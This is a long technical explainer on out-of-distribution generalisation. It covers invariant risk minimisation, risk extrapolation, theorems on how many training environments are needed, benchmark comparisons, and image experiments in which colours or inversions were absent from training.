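The test environment is a weighted sum of the training environments. Shape and label have the same joint distribution everywhere, and only the rate of disagreement changes. If the 10% environment has weight $w$ and the 20% environment has weight $1-w$, we need $0.1w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.9$, which gives $w = -7$:

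$$P_{test} = -7\,P_{10\%} + 8\,P_{20\%}$$

Accuracy is an average over the distribution, so test accuracy is the sum of the training accuracies with the same weights. The colour-only rule gets $-7(0.9) + 8(0.8) = 0.1$ and the shape-only rule gets $-7(0.75) + 8(0.75) = 0.75$, as in the table. The weights sum to one but one of them is negative, so the test environment is in the affine hull of the training environments and outside their convex hull. An environment with blue digits is outside both hulls because a blue digit, like the cow in snow, has zero probability in every training environment.

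### Robust optimisation and mixtures of environments

One alternative to ERM is robust optimisation, which minimises the worst risk among the training environments instead of the average:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in E_{tr}} \left[R_e(f) - r_e\right]$$

The optional baseline $r_e$ accounts for some environments being harder than others. When the baselines are zero, a low worst-case risk also means a low risk on every mixture of the training environments, since an average with non-negative weights can't exceed its largest term.

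Robust optimisation doesn't help with Colored MNIST. The colour-only rule has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training environments, so its worst case is 20%, while the shape-only rule has a worst case of 25%. Robust optimisation therefore also favours colour. Colour is the right choice for any mixture of the two environments, because it is wrong in only 10% to 20% of the images. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a solution to the robust problem is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks, so robust optimisation is in effect ERM with different weights on the environments.

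### Risk extrapolation

Risk extrapolation (REx) also minimises a worst case, but it allows negative weights. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives two versions. The minimax version lets each weight fall as low as $-\beta$. With $m$ training environments, its objective is

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \geq -\beta}} \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) = (1 + m\beta)\max_e R_e(f) - \beta \sum_e R_e(f)$$

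With error rates as risks, the colour-only rule scores $(1 + 2\beta)(0.2) - 0.3\beta = 0.2 + 0.1\beta$, and the shape-only rule scores 0.25 for every $\beta$. The shape-only rule therefore has the lower score once $\beta$ exceeds 0.5. At $\beta = 7$, the worst weights are exactly −7 and 8, and the colour-only rule scores 0.9, its actual error rate in the test environment.

The variance version, V-REx, is simpler and trains a little more stably:

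$$\beta\,\text{Var}(R_1, \ldots, R_m) + \sum_e R_e(f)$$

The colour-only rule's two risks have a variance of 0.0025 and a sum of 0.3, while the shape-only rule's have a variance of zero and a sum of 0.5. Here $\beta$ has to exceed 80 for the shape-only rule to score better. In both versions, a large $\beta$ forces the risks to be nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the predictor has the same risk at every point of the affine hull, because the weights sum to one.

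Equal risks are the wrong goal if some environments are noisier than others. In the earlier example with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$, the best rule uses only $X_1$ and has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. REx penalises this rule for the difference. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that REx does worse than IRM on such tasks. Subtracting a baseline from each risk could help, but that requires knowing how noisy each environment is.

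### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't require equal risks. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features of the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in E_{tr}} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e \in E_{tr}$$

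The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every training environment, given the features. A representation that contains only colour fails because the right level of confidence in colour is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other. The right level of confidence in shape is 75% in both, so a representation that contains only shape meets the constraint.

This constraint is hard to enforce, since it contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

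$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e \in E_{tr}} \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

$\Phi$ now makes the whole prediction, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. The derivative is zero if slightly rescaling the output would not reduce the risk in that environment.

A colour-only model that is always 85% confident is underconfident in the 10% environment and overconfident in the 20% environment. With cross-entropy loss, the two derivatives are about −0.087 and 0.087, so the total penalty is only $0.015\lambda$. Summed over the two environments, the model's loss is about 0.28 lower than that of a shape-only model, so the penalty outweighs this advantage only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. If the training environments were at 14% and 16%, $\lambda$ would have to be above about 460.

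So the penalty weakens quickly as the training environments become more alike. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove more generally that each environment's penalty is at most a constant times the total training loss, so a model with a low enough loss nearly satisfies the constraint whichever features it uses. They propose applying REx's negative weights to the penalty itself, and report better accuracy than existing variants of IRM on synthetic data and four image datasets.

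### Results, and the choice of hyperparameters

The table shows average accuracy over the two training environments and accuracy in the test environment, from the original papers on IRM and REx.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| REx, minimax version | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| REx, variance version | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
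| Best possible shape-only rule | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% that colour alone would give, so it must also have memorised some of the images. IRM and REx came fairly close to the grayscale model, which could not use colour.

However, the researchers chose the hyperparameters, such as the size of the penalty, using data from the test distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges this and presents the results only to show that the methods can work when properly tuned. Tuning on held-out images from the training environments would have led to the wrong choice, because colour predicts the label better than shape in those images too.

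Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the choice of tuning data affects accuracy. They hid each of the three environments in turn and averaged the accuracies on the hidden ones. When they tuned on held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 52.0%, V-REx 51.8% and ERM 51.5%. When they tuned on data from the hidden environment, the scores were 67.7%, 67.0% and 57.8%. Nearly all of the advantage of IRM and V-REx over ERM therefore depended on data from the hidden environment, which an engineer would not have.

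### One equation per environment

For linear predictors, we can see how additional environments narrow down the possible rules. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a vector of weights $v$ satisfies IRM's constraint in some representation exactly when

$$v \cdot \nabla R_e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

This is one equation for each environment. In the example with the cause $X_1$ and the effect $X_2$, let their weights be $a$ and $b$. With squared error, the equation for an environment with variance $\sigma^2$ works out as

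$$a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 + \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2} = a + 2b$$

A single environment leaves an ellipse of solutions, and nearly all of them use $X_2$. With two environments, $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, subtracting one equation from the other gives $b^2/10 = b^2/20$, so $b = 0$. Then $a^2 = a$, so $a = 0$ or $a = 1$. The rule with $a = 0$ always predicts zero and has a higher risk, so IRM selects the correct rule, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

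If a blue sensor reads zero in every environment, the blue weight drops out of all these equations, so adding more such environments doesn't constrain it.

With more inputs, the number of environments matters as well. Suppose there are $d$ inputs and the representation has rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent features. Arjovsky and colleagues say that the training environments are in linear general position of degree $r$ if there are more than

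$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them and, for every nonzero vector $x$,

$$\dim \text{span}\left\{ \mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,x - \mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon] : e \in E_{tr} \right\} > d - r$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the label. The vectors depend on how the inputs vary together and relate to the noise in each environment. If the environments are identical, so are the vectors, and they span at most one dimension. Splitting one dataset at random into twenty parts therefore doesn't create twenty useful environments. Splitting it by some variable can create real differences but may also introduce new spurious correlations.

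If the training environments are in linear general position, a representation of rank $r$ that satisfies the constraint in those environments also satisfies it in every other environment the model allows. Each training environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of candidate solutions. IRM needs more than $d - r + d/r$ environments. With $d = 10$ and $r = 5$, this formula gives $10 - 5 + 10/5 = 7$, so IRM needs eight. With $r = 1$ it gives 19, so IRM needs twenty. A representation that keeps more features needs fewer environments, but if five of the ten dimensions are spurious, it can't keep more than five without including spurious ones.

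The number of environments the theorem gives is sufficient but not always necessary. For the two-input example it is four, although two were enough, and Arjovsky and colleagues also found that two often sufficed in their experiments. They prove that almost every set of input covariances satisfies the span condition. This is reassuring only if the environments differ at least a little in every relevant direction, and environments with the same dead sensor do not.

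### When spurious dimensions outnumber environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact number of training environments needed in a simple classification problem. The label is 1 or −1. The invariant features have a bell-shaped distribution whose mean depends only on the label. The means of the $d_s$ spurious features depend on both the label and the environment. The learner receives linear mixtures of all these features, with unlimited examples from each environment.

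If there are more than $d_s$ environments, IRM finds the classifier that uses only the invariant features, except in degenerate cases. If there are $d_s$ or fewer and the spurious means are linearly independent, some classifier that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training risk than the correct classifier, so IRM does not select the correct one.

To see why, take two spurious features, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and one invariant feature with mean 1. All three have variance 1. The table gives the spurious means when the label is 1, and the signs reverse when the label is −1.

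| Environment | Mean of $s_1$ | Mean of $s_2$ | Mean of $s_1 + s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Test | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Suppose the learner has only training environments A and B. Each spurious feature is unstable, but their sum has the same distribution in both environments, so it looks invariant. The best classifier that uses the invariant feature and the sum is right 99% of the time in A and B, compared with 84% for the invariant feature alone. In the test environment, the classifier that uses the sum is right about 7% of the time.

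Adding environment C exposes the sum, because its mean there is 4 rather than 3. No other combination of $s_1$ and $s_2$ has the same mean in all three environments, because the points (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) don't lie on one line. Ruling out every misleading combination of two spurious dimensions therefore takes three environments, and with a thousand dimensions it would take 1,001. Researchers usually have only a handful of environments, and they would expect a set of images to have far more spurious dimensions than that.

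### Nonlinear predictors

Additional environments don't narrow down nonlinear predictors in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this with a predictor that behaves well near the training data and badly elsewhere. They draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each label in each training environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside these balls and uses all the features outside them, as ERM would.

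This works because, in high dimensions, most examples lie at about the same distance from their mean. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, that distance is about 10 units, so a ball with a radius of about 14 around each mean contains nearly all the examples. By the paper's theorem, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside. IRMv1's penalty is on the order of the square of that fraction, so it is practically zero. But if a new environment's spurious means are well outside all the balls, the predictor gives the same answers as ERM for nearly every example there. If the spurious features are also strong enough and their relation to the label reverses, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

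Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fails unless the training environments approximately "cover" the possible environments, in which case ERM would do just as well. The same construction works against REx. The theorem shows that IRM's objective does not exclude the constructed predictor, but gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find it. To behave this way, a network would have to represent many balls in a very particular arrangement, and an inductive bias towards simpler rules could prevent that.

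### Assumptions that reduce the number

The linear threshold of $d_s + 1$ applies to IRM, but some other methods need fewer environments because they use more information from each one.

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, start from the same model as Rosenfeld and colleagues. Their simplest method averages the inputs with a positive label in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages differ only in spurious directions. The method removes those directions and runs ERM on what remains. With environments A, B and C, the differences include (1, −1) and (0, 1) in the two spurious coordinates, so the method removes both coordinates. With A and B alone, the only difference is (1, −1), so the method would keep the misleading sum. It therefore also needs $d_s + 1$ environments, but it avoids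 IRM's difficult optimisation problem.

With $k$ classes, the number of environments needed falls to $d_s/k$, rounded up, plus 1. Each class provides its own set of differences between environments, so for 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, 11 environments give $10 \times 10 = 100$ differences. This requires the spurious means of different classes to move in different directions. In the two-class model above, the second class adds no new directions because the means for the label −1 mirror those for the label 1.

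Wang and colleagues need only two environments if they compare variances instead of averages. Suppose every spurious feature has a variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, while the invariant features keep the same variance. The difference between the two covariance matrices is 3 in every spurious direction and 0 in every invariant one, which identifies all the spurious directions at once. But this relies on the assumption that all the spurious features share a single variance within each environment. The comparison would wrongly identify a spurious feature as invariant if its variance stayed the same while the others changed.

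These methods treat a lack of change as evidence that a direction is safe, which is sensible when every spurious feature has had a chance to change. A blue sensor that is dead in every environment has the same average and variance everywhere, so subspace recovery would keep blue as an invariant feature.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) needs a number of environments that grows only with $\log d_s$. It assumes that the spurious features' covariance matrix in each environment includes a random component that affects every direction. The algorithm divides the environments into small groups. It finds the largest set of directions in which the features' distributions for each label match across the first group, and discards the rest. It then repeats this on the remaining directions with a new group. Some misleading combinations will match by coincidence within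 one group, as $s_1 + s_2$ did in A and B, but they are unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions. If that fraction were a half, it would take about ten rounds to remove a thousand dimensions.

The reduction in the number of environments needed depends on the algorithm as well as the assumption. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM can still fail with $d_s$ or fewer environments when the covariances are random in this way. They also describe a method that needs only a constant number of environments, but consider it too brittle to use outside this exact model.

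Calibration is another test of stability. If a classifier is calibrated, 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% probability of illness are ill. If the true figure is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between them. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that a linear classifier that is calibrated in more than $2d_s$ environments in general position uses no spurious features. This takes more environments than the other methods, but it allows the spurious features to have any covariance matrix in each environment. For regression with $d_c$ causal features, the number of environments must exceed both $d_c + 2$ and $d_s$.

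Calibration is also stricter than IRMv1 in one respect. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss, so errors at different confidence levels can cancel out. In Wald and colleagues' simplified Colored MNIST, which has one bit for shape and one for colour, IRMv1 selects a solution that still uses colour. Requiring calibration at every confidence level leaves only the correct classifier and a constant one.

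The table compares these results for 100 spurious dimensions. They all assume linear mixtures of features and unlimited data from each environment.

| Method | Environments needed | With $d_s = 100$ | Assumption about the spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | $d_s + 1$ | 101 | Their means differ in every spurious direction |
| Subspace recovery from averages | $d_s + 1$ | 101 | The same |
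| The same with ten classes | $d_s/10$, rounded up, plus 1 | 11 | The means also move differently for each class |
| Subspace recovery from covariances | 2 | 2 | They share one variance, which differs between environments |
| Iterative feature matching | of order $\log d_s$ | unspecified constant × 4.6 | Their covariances vary at random in every direction |
| Calibration of a classifier | $2d_s + 1$ | 201 | Any covariance matrix, in general position |

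### Environments as a sample

These counts all assume a particular model of how environments differ. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) show that, in the worst case, any learning algorithm needs a number of training environments that grows at least as a power of $1/\epsilon$ to get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible error. More data from each environment cannot make up for having too few environments.

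Suppose that 1% of cameras have a working blue sensor and an engineer collects pictures from 100 cameras chosen at random. The chance that none of them records blue is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Collecting a million pictures from each camera wouldn't change this figure. The engineer needs several hundred cameras to be reasonably sure of including at least one that records blue. A result can require only two environments because its assumptions rule out this kind of surprise.

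In experiments on standard image benchmarks, Wang, Wu and Zhang found that accuracy in unseen environments rose steadily with the number of training environments. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) tested a method designed for environments that vary in a structured way. On a toy two-class problem, the method's error was below 10% after training on 20 environments and below 5% with more than 50. The test environments lay on a fixed grid, so a larger set of training environments would also have included closer neighbours for each of them.

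### Interpolation and extrapolation as a repeated game

Many researchers believed that ERM could interpolate between environments but not extrapolate beyond them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, examined this belief by treating the problem as a game with many rounds. In each round, the player chooses a predictor, and then an adversary chooses a weighted combination of some fixed environments. The player suffers the risk $f_t$ of the predictor on that combination. After $T$ rounds, the player's regret is the total risk minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight:

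$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\hat\beta_t) - \min_\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta)$$

$\hat\beta_t$ denotes the parameters the player chooses in round $t$. The losses are strongly convex, meaning roughly that they are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

If the adversary can only use mixtures, ERM applied to all the environments seen so far has regret that grows as $\log T$. No algorithm can improve on this rate, even one that knows in advance which environments the adversary can mix.

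The problem becomes much harder once the adversary can use negative weights. Suppose the risks in two environments are $\beta^2$ and $\beta^4 + \frac{1}{2}\beta^2$. Both are bowl-shaped and lowest at zero. Twice the first minus the second is $1.5\beta^2 - \beta^4$, which rises on either side of zero and then falls without limit, so it is no longer bowl-shaped. Rosenfeld and colleagues use functions like these to prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ if the adversary reacts to each choice. If the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, slower growth is possible, but finding the right predictors is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

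The gap is smaller if we ignore computing time. The best achievable regret against this weaker adversary is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and a version of ERM with added random noise reaches it if it can solve the difficult optimisation problems. For $T = 10{,}000$, $\log T$ is about 9 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, so the average regret per round, ignoring constants, is about 0.001 for mixtures and 0.01 with negative weights.

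ERM is optimal in this game, despite failing badly on Colored MNIST, because the player learns from each new environment. ERM would misclassify most digits the first time the colours reversed, but that round would then become part of its training data. The result is useful for a system that its developers keep retraining, but much less useful if the first failure is the one that matters. The adversary is also limited to combinations of known environments, so it can't introduce a blue digit.

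### The DomainBed comparison

Several of these methods did well in their inventors' own experiments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed testbed to compare them under the same conditions. They ran 14 algorithms on seven image datasets and trained 58,000 models. For each dataset, they hid one environment, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They also compared three ways of choosing hyperparameters: using held-out data from the training environments, leaving out one whole training environment at a time, and using data from the test environment. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and four of the alternatives.

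| Algorithm | Tuned on held-out training data | Tuned on a left-out training environment | Tuned on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| Robust optimisation (Group DRO) | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one percentage point. This holds for the first and last columns, but CORAL is 1.8 points ahead in the middle column. They found none of the improvements statistically significant. CORAL matches the averages and covariances of learned features across environments, much as iterative feature matching does. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues regard their theorem as partial support for such methods.

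The theorems would lead us to expect these small gains. Four of the datasets have only four environments each, which leaves three for training, enough for at most two spurious dimensions by the $d_s + 1$ count. But the comparison isn't a clean test of the theorems, because most of the datasets don't contain a feature like colour in Colored MNIST, whose relation to the label reverses. In the 2020 version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the environments in the other six datasets change what the images look like but probably not how images relate to labels. A typical task is to train on photographs and test on cartoons, and they doubt whether a network should be able to do this at all. Many of the algorithms can also behave like ERM if the hyperparameter search sets their penalties close to zero, which helps explain the similar scores.

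The choice of network affected accuracy more than most of the algorithms did. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one of the same family raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points. Both networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

These figures are from 2021 and do not cover later methods. Gains have been larger on other benchmarks. Wald and colleagues fine-tuned models to be calibrated in every training environment and tested them on satellite images from new regions. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.6% with ERM to 44.2%. On tissue images from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the ERM results had a standard deviation of 14 points between training runs. The satellite result is better evidence that using the differences between environments can help in practice, since its standard deviations were below two points.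 But it comes from one dataset, and accuracy was still under 50%.

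## Image experiments in which a colour was missing from training

When a benchmark swaps photographs for cartoons, colours, outlines and backgrounds all change together, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it. Experiments that alter only an image's colours come much closer to the dead blue sensor. They also help to explain why a network fails when a new colour appears. There are three main candidates:

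- Untrained weights: if a channel was always zero in training, the weights attached to it received no training signal.
- Unfamiliar statistics: many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal activity using averages stored during training. New colours can make those averages wrong.
- Correlation with the label: if most yellow flowers in training belonged to one species, the network may have learned to use the colour itself.

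### Digits in a single colour

In *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023) made three coloured versions of the MNIST digits. In one, every digit is green, so the red and blue channels are always zero. In another, each digit is a single colour, chosen at random from red, green and blue. In the third, each image has three horizontal bands, one in each colour. Colour is unrelated to the digit in all three versions.

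They trained one copy of a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, on each version. All three copies started with the same weights.

| Training images | Test: green only | Test: one random colour | Test: three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green only | 99% | 40% | 21% |
| One random colour per image | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Three bands | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The 40% figure overstates the network's accuracy on red and blue digits, because about a third of the images in that test set are green. If the network gets 99% of the green images right, they contribute 33 percentage points, which leaves an accuracy of about 10% on the red and blue digits, no better than guessing. On the three-band images, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was above 92% for every digit.

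The network trained on one random colour per image was trained on no images that mixed colours, but it lost only two points on the three-band images. Its weights for all three channels had been trained, and most small patches of a banded image contain a single colour, as in training. The same experiment with pictures of clothing gave similar results. Green-only training gave 91%, 49% and 25% on the three test sets, while training on one random colour gave 85% on the banded images.

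The evidence that untrained weights caused the errors is strong here. Copying the first layer's trained green weights into its red and blue weights would make that layer produce the same output for a digit of any colour, provided the digits are equally bright in every version, as Elavarthi and colleagues intended. The network would then be right 99% of the time on all three test sets, without any change to the later layers.

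Accuracy also depended on the type of normalisation. The original network used batch normalisation, which applies averages stored during training. Elavarthi and colleagues replaced it with layer normalisation, which calculates new averages for each image. This raised accuracy from 40% to 56% on single random colours and from 21% to 47% on the banded images. The mismatch between the stored averages and the test images probably worsened the damage from the untrained weights. The experiment can't be used to measure by how much, because changing the normalisation also changes what the network learns. Even with layer normalisation, accuracy on red and blue digits was only about 35%, by the same calculation as before.

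### What a convolutional network shares

A linear classifier has a separate weight for every pixel in every colour channel. If it were trained only on green images of 32 by 32 pixels, 2,048 of the 3,072 weights for each digit would receive no training signal, and nothing it learned about green would carry over to red.

In a convolutional network, only the first layer has separate weights for each colour. Each filter in that layer adds up its responses to the three channels, and later layers work with these sums. The network of Elavarthi and colleagues has about 1.5 million parameters. If its first layer had 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, green-only training would leave the $2 \times 9 \times 32 = 576$ weights for red and blue untrained, or less than 0.04% of the total.

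This sharing can make a convolutional network fail less than a linear model. Even random filters preserve some information about where an object's outlines are, and the later layers can use some of it. That may be why accuracy on red and blue clothing was about 28%, well above chance. But the later layers receive only what passes through the first layer, so a few hundred bad weights there can ruin the result, as they did for the digits.

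A convolutional network shares weights across positions in an image but not across colour channels, so its trained filters still work when an object moves to a new place but not when it moves to a new channel. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) shows the effect of sharing weights when an input never varied in training. Networks had to copy a five-digit binary number. All the training numbers were even, so the last digit was always 0, and all the test numbers were odd. A one-layer network with separate weights for each position generalised poorly, while a one-layer convolutional network, which uses the same weights at every position, copied every test number correctly.

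### Negatives

Inverting an image can produce pixel values that were absent from training, even when every channel was active. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on normal images and tested them on negatives, in which each pixel value $x$ becomes $1 - x$. For example, MNIST's white digits on black become black digits on white. People usually find negatives easy to recognise.

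| Model, trained on normal images | MNIST negatives | CIFAR-10 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0% | not reported |
| Fully connected network | about 8% | not reported |
| Convolutional network without batch normalisation | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| Convolutional network with batch normalisation | 28.3% | 38.7% |

On normal test images, the last of these networks scored 99.5% on MNIST and 79.7% on CIFAR-10.

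Simple algebra explains why the linear classifier did worse than guessing. Its score for class $k$ is $s_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, so its score for the negative is

$$s_k(1 - x) = (w_k \cdot 1 + 2b_k) - s_k(x)$$

where $w_k \cdot 1$ is the sum of the weights. Apart from a constant for each class, inverting the image reverses the order of the scores. The correct class, which normally comes first, tends to come last. The constants make matters less predictable, because they include the weights on corner pixels that were black throughout training.

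Something similar happens inside a convolutional network. The weights of a filter that detects edges add up to roughly zero, so inverting the image mainly changes the sign of the filter's response. A ReLU then blocks the responses it used to let through, and vice versa, so different neurons respond to the same edges.

The likely causes of these failures are reversed responses and the weights on pixels that never varied, but the design doesn't separate the two. A correlation with the label can't explain the failures, because every class had only normal images in training. Batch normalisation can't explain them either, because the networks without it did worse.

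Hosseini and colleagues also trained a network on both normal and negative images, and another on both but with the negatives deliberately mislabelled. For example, every negative of a car had the label "bird". These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Normal test images | Negatives, true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Normal and negative | 78.3% | 78.5% |
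| Normal and mislabelled negative | 75.4% | 4.2% |

A convolutional network can therefore learn either to ignore inversion or to change its answer because of it, with little effect on its accuracy on normal images. On MNIST, all three networks scored 99.5% on normal test images, so testing on those images alone could not have distinguished them.

### Negatives of nine classes

In the next experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on normal images of all ten classes and negatives of nine, then tested them on negatives of the tenth. Each class was left out in turn. Networks with batch normalisation averaged 97.7% accuracy on MNIST and 75.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure somewhat overstates how well the networks generalised, because the normal versions of the test images were in the training set. Even so, the networks learned something about inversion from nine classes that they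 could apply to the tenth.

Without batch normalisation, accuracy was 0% on MNIST and 15.6% on CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks scored 0% on MNIST with or without it. These zeros suggest that the networks relied on a correlation between background colour and label. No training image showed the tenth digit on a white background, so a network could fit the data perfectly either by ruling out that digit whenever the background was white or by ignoring the background. Batch normalisation affected which rule the network learned, but the experiment doesn't show how.

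Hosseini and colleagues also trained a network on normal digits together with normal and negative images of the letters A to J, and it then recognised 99.8% of negative digits. Accuracy on negative digits fell from 28.3% with no negative letters in training to 0% with 10 to 100, but reached 99% with about 10,000. When there were only a few negative letters, the network probably learned to treat any white background as a sign of a letter. A few examples of the missing variation were therefore worse than none, whereas in the linear model a few blue pictures gave an unreliable estimate of the blue weight.

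The variation also had to involve meaningful shapes. Adding random noise and its negatives left accuracy on negative digits at about 30%.

Initial weights also affected the results, as they did for the linear model's blue weight. Hosseini and colleagues trained a network first on normal and negative letters, then only on normal digits. It recognised 95.4% of negative digits. When they mislabelled the negative letters in the first stage, it recognised about 30%, roughly the same as with random initial weights.

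### Blue backgrounds in training, red at test

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which only the background colour changed. The training images showed light characters or items of clothing on a blue background, and the test images had a red background. The classifier was a small convolutional network whose published description includes no normalisation layers. As a control, the researchers trained the same network with additional images from a second network, which had learned from MNIST to turn blue backgrounds red.

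| Images | Ordinary training | With recoloured images |
|---|---|---|
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Q-MNIST (handwritten digits) | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 69.3% | 81.4% |
| E-MNIST (letters) | 63.5% | 86.1% |
| K-MNIST (cursive Japanese characters) | 47.9% | 89.1% |

The published comparison doesn't include accuracy on blue backgrounds, so the exact drop in accuracy from blue to red is unknown. In the control, the network did better on red backgrounds with the same labelled images, by 41 points for the Japanese characters but only about 3 for the USPS digits. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis that includes a version of this work, Robey (2024) interprets the larger gaps as overfitting to blue backgrounds.

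It helps to look at each channel separately. If the blue and red are pure and the character is white, the channels look like this:

| Channel | On a blue background (training) | On a red background (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | character visible | almost solid |
| Green | character visible | character visible |
| Blue | almost solid | character visible |

Every channel carried a signal, and the green channel was the same in training and at test, so a network that used only green would have made no additional errors. But the red and green channels were identical in every training image, like the two inputs that always moved together in the linear example, so nothing in the training data would have made gradient descent put more weight on green than on red.

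Background colour was also unrelated to the label, so the most plausible explanation is that the network had learned to rely on red as well as green. The blue weights may have contributed, since an almost solid blue channel gives little information about how to set them. Testing the network on images in which only the red channel had changed could separate the two effects.

### Brightness and contrast

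*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* also tested shifts in brightness and contrast on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In one experiment, the training images had average pixel values below 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the test images had averages above 180. Ordinary training gave 30.5% accuracy, and adding artificially brightened images raised it to 70.9%. In another experiment, the difference between the lightest and darkest pixel was below 80 in the training images and above 190 in the test images. Accuracy was 55.9% with ordinary training and 74.3% with artificially altered images.

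There is reason to expect higher contrast to do less damage than added brightness. If a ReLU network has no constant terms, tripling every pixel value triples every output, so the highest score stays the highest. Adding the same amount to every pixel can change which score is highest. Real networks have constant terms, however, and these experiments didn't isolate the effect of brightness or contrast, because the researchers selected existing photographs by those properties. Bright photographs may differ from dark ones in other ways, such as the colour of the wall.

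### Grey training and colour testing

Grey images are a less severe restriction than green ones. In a grey pixel, the red, green and blue values are equal, so all three channels vary and only the differences between them are missing. A pure red pixel can be split into a grey part and a part at right angles to every grey:

$$(1, 0, 0) = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

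A filter with the same weights for all three colour channels responds only to the grey part of a red pixel, so the network treats a red object as dark grey. After green-only training, however, no part of a red pixel lies in the span of the training colours.

Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023), in *What's color got to do with it?*, tested this with face recognition. They took a dataset of about 4.2 million photographs and removed the 6% that were already grey. They trained one set of networks on the remaining colour photographs and another on grey versions of them. They then tested how well both sets of networks matched faces in mainly colour photographs. The table gives average accuracy on five standard tests for one of the two training losses they used.

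| Network | Trained in colour | Trained in grey |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.38% | 96.13% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.28% | 97.19% |
| ResNet-101 | 97.45% | 97.48% |

The difference was statistically significant only for ResNet-18, the smallest network. With the other loss, ResNet-18's gap was 0.37 points, and the larger networks again had much smaller gaps.

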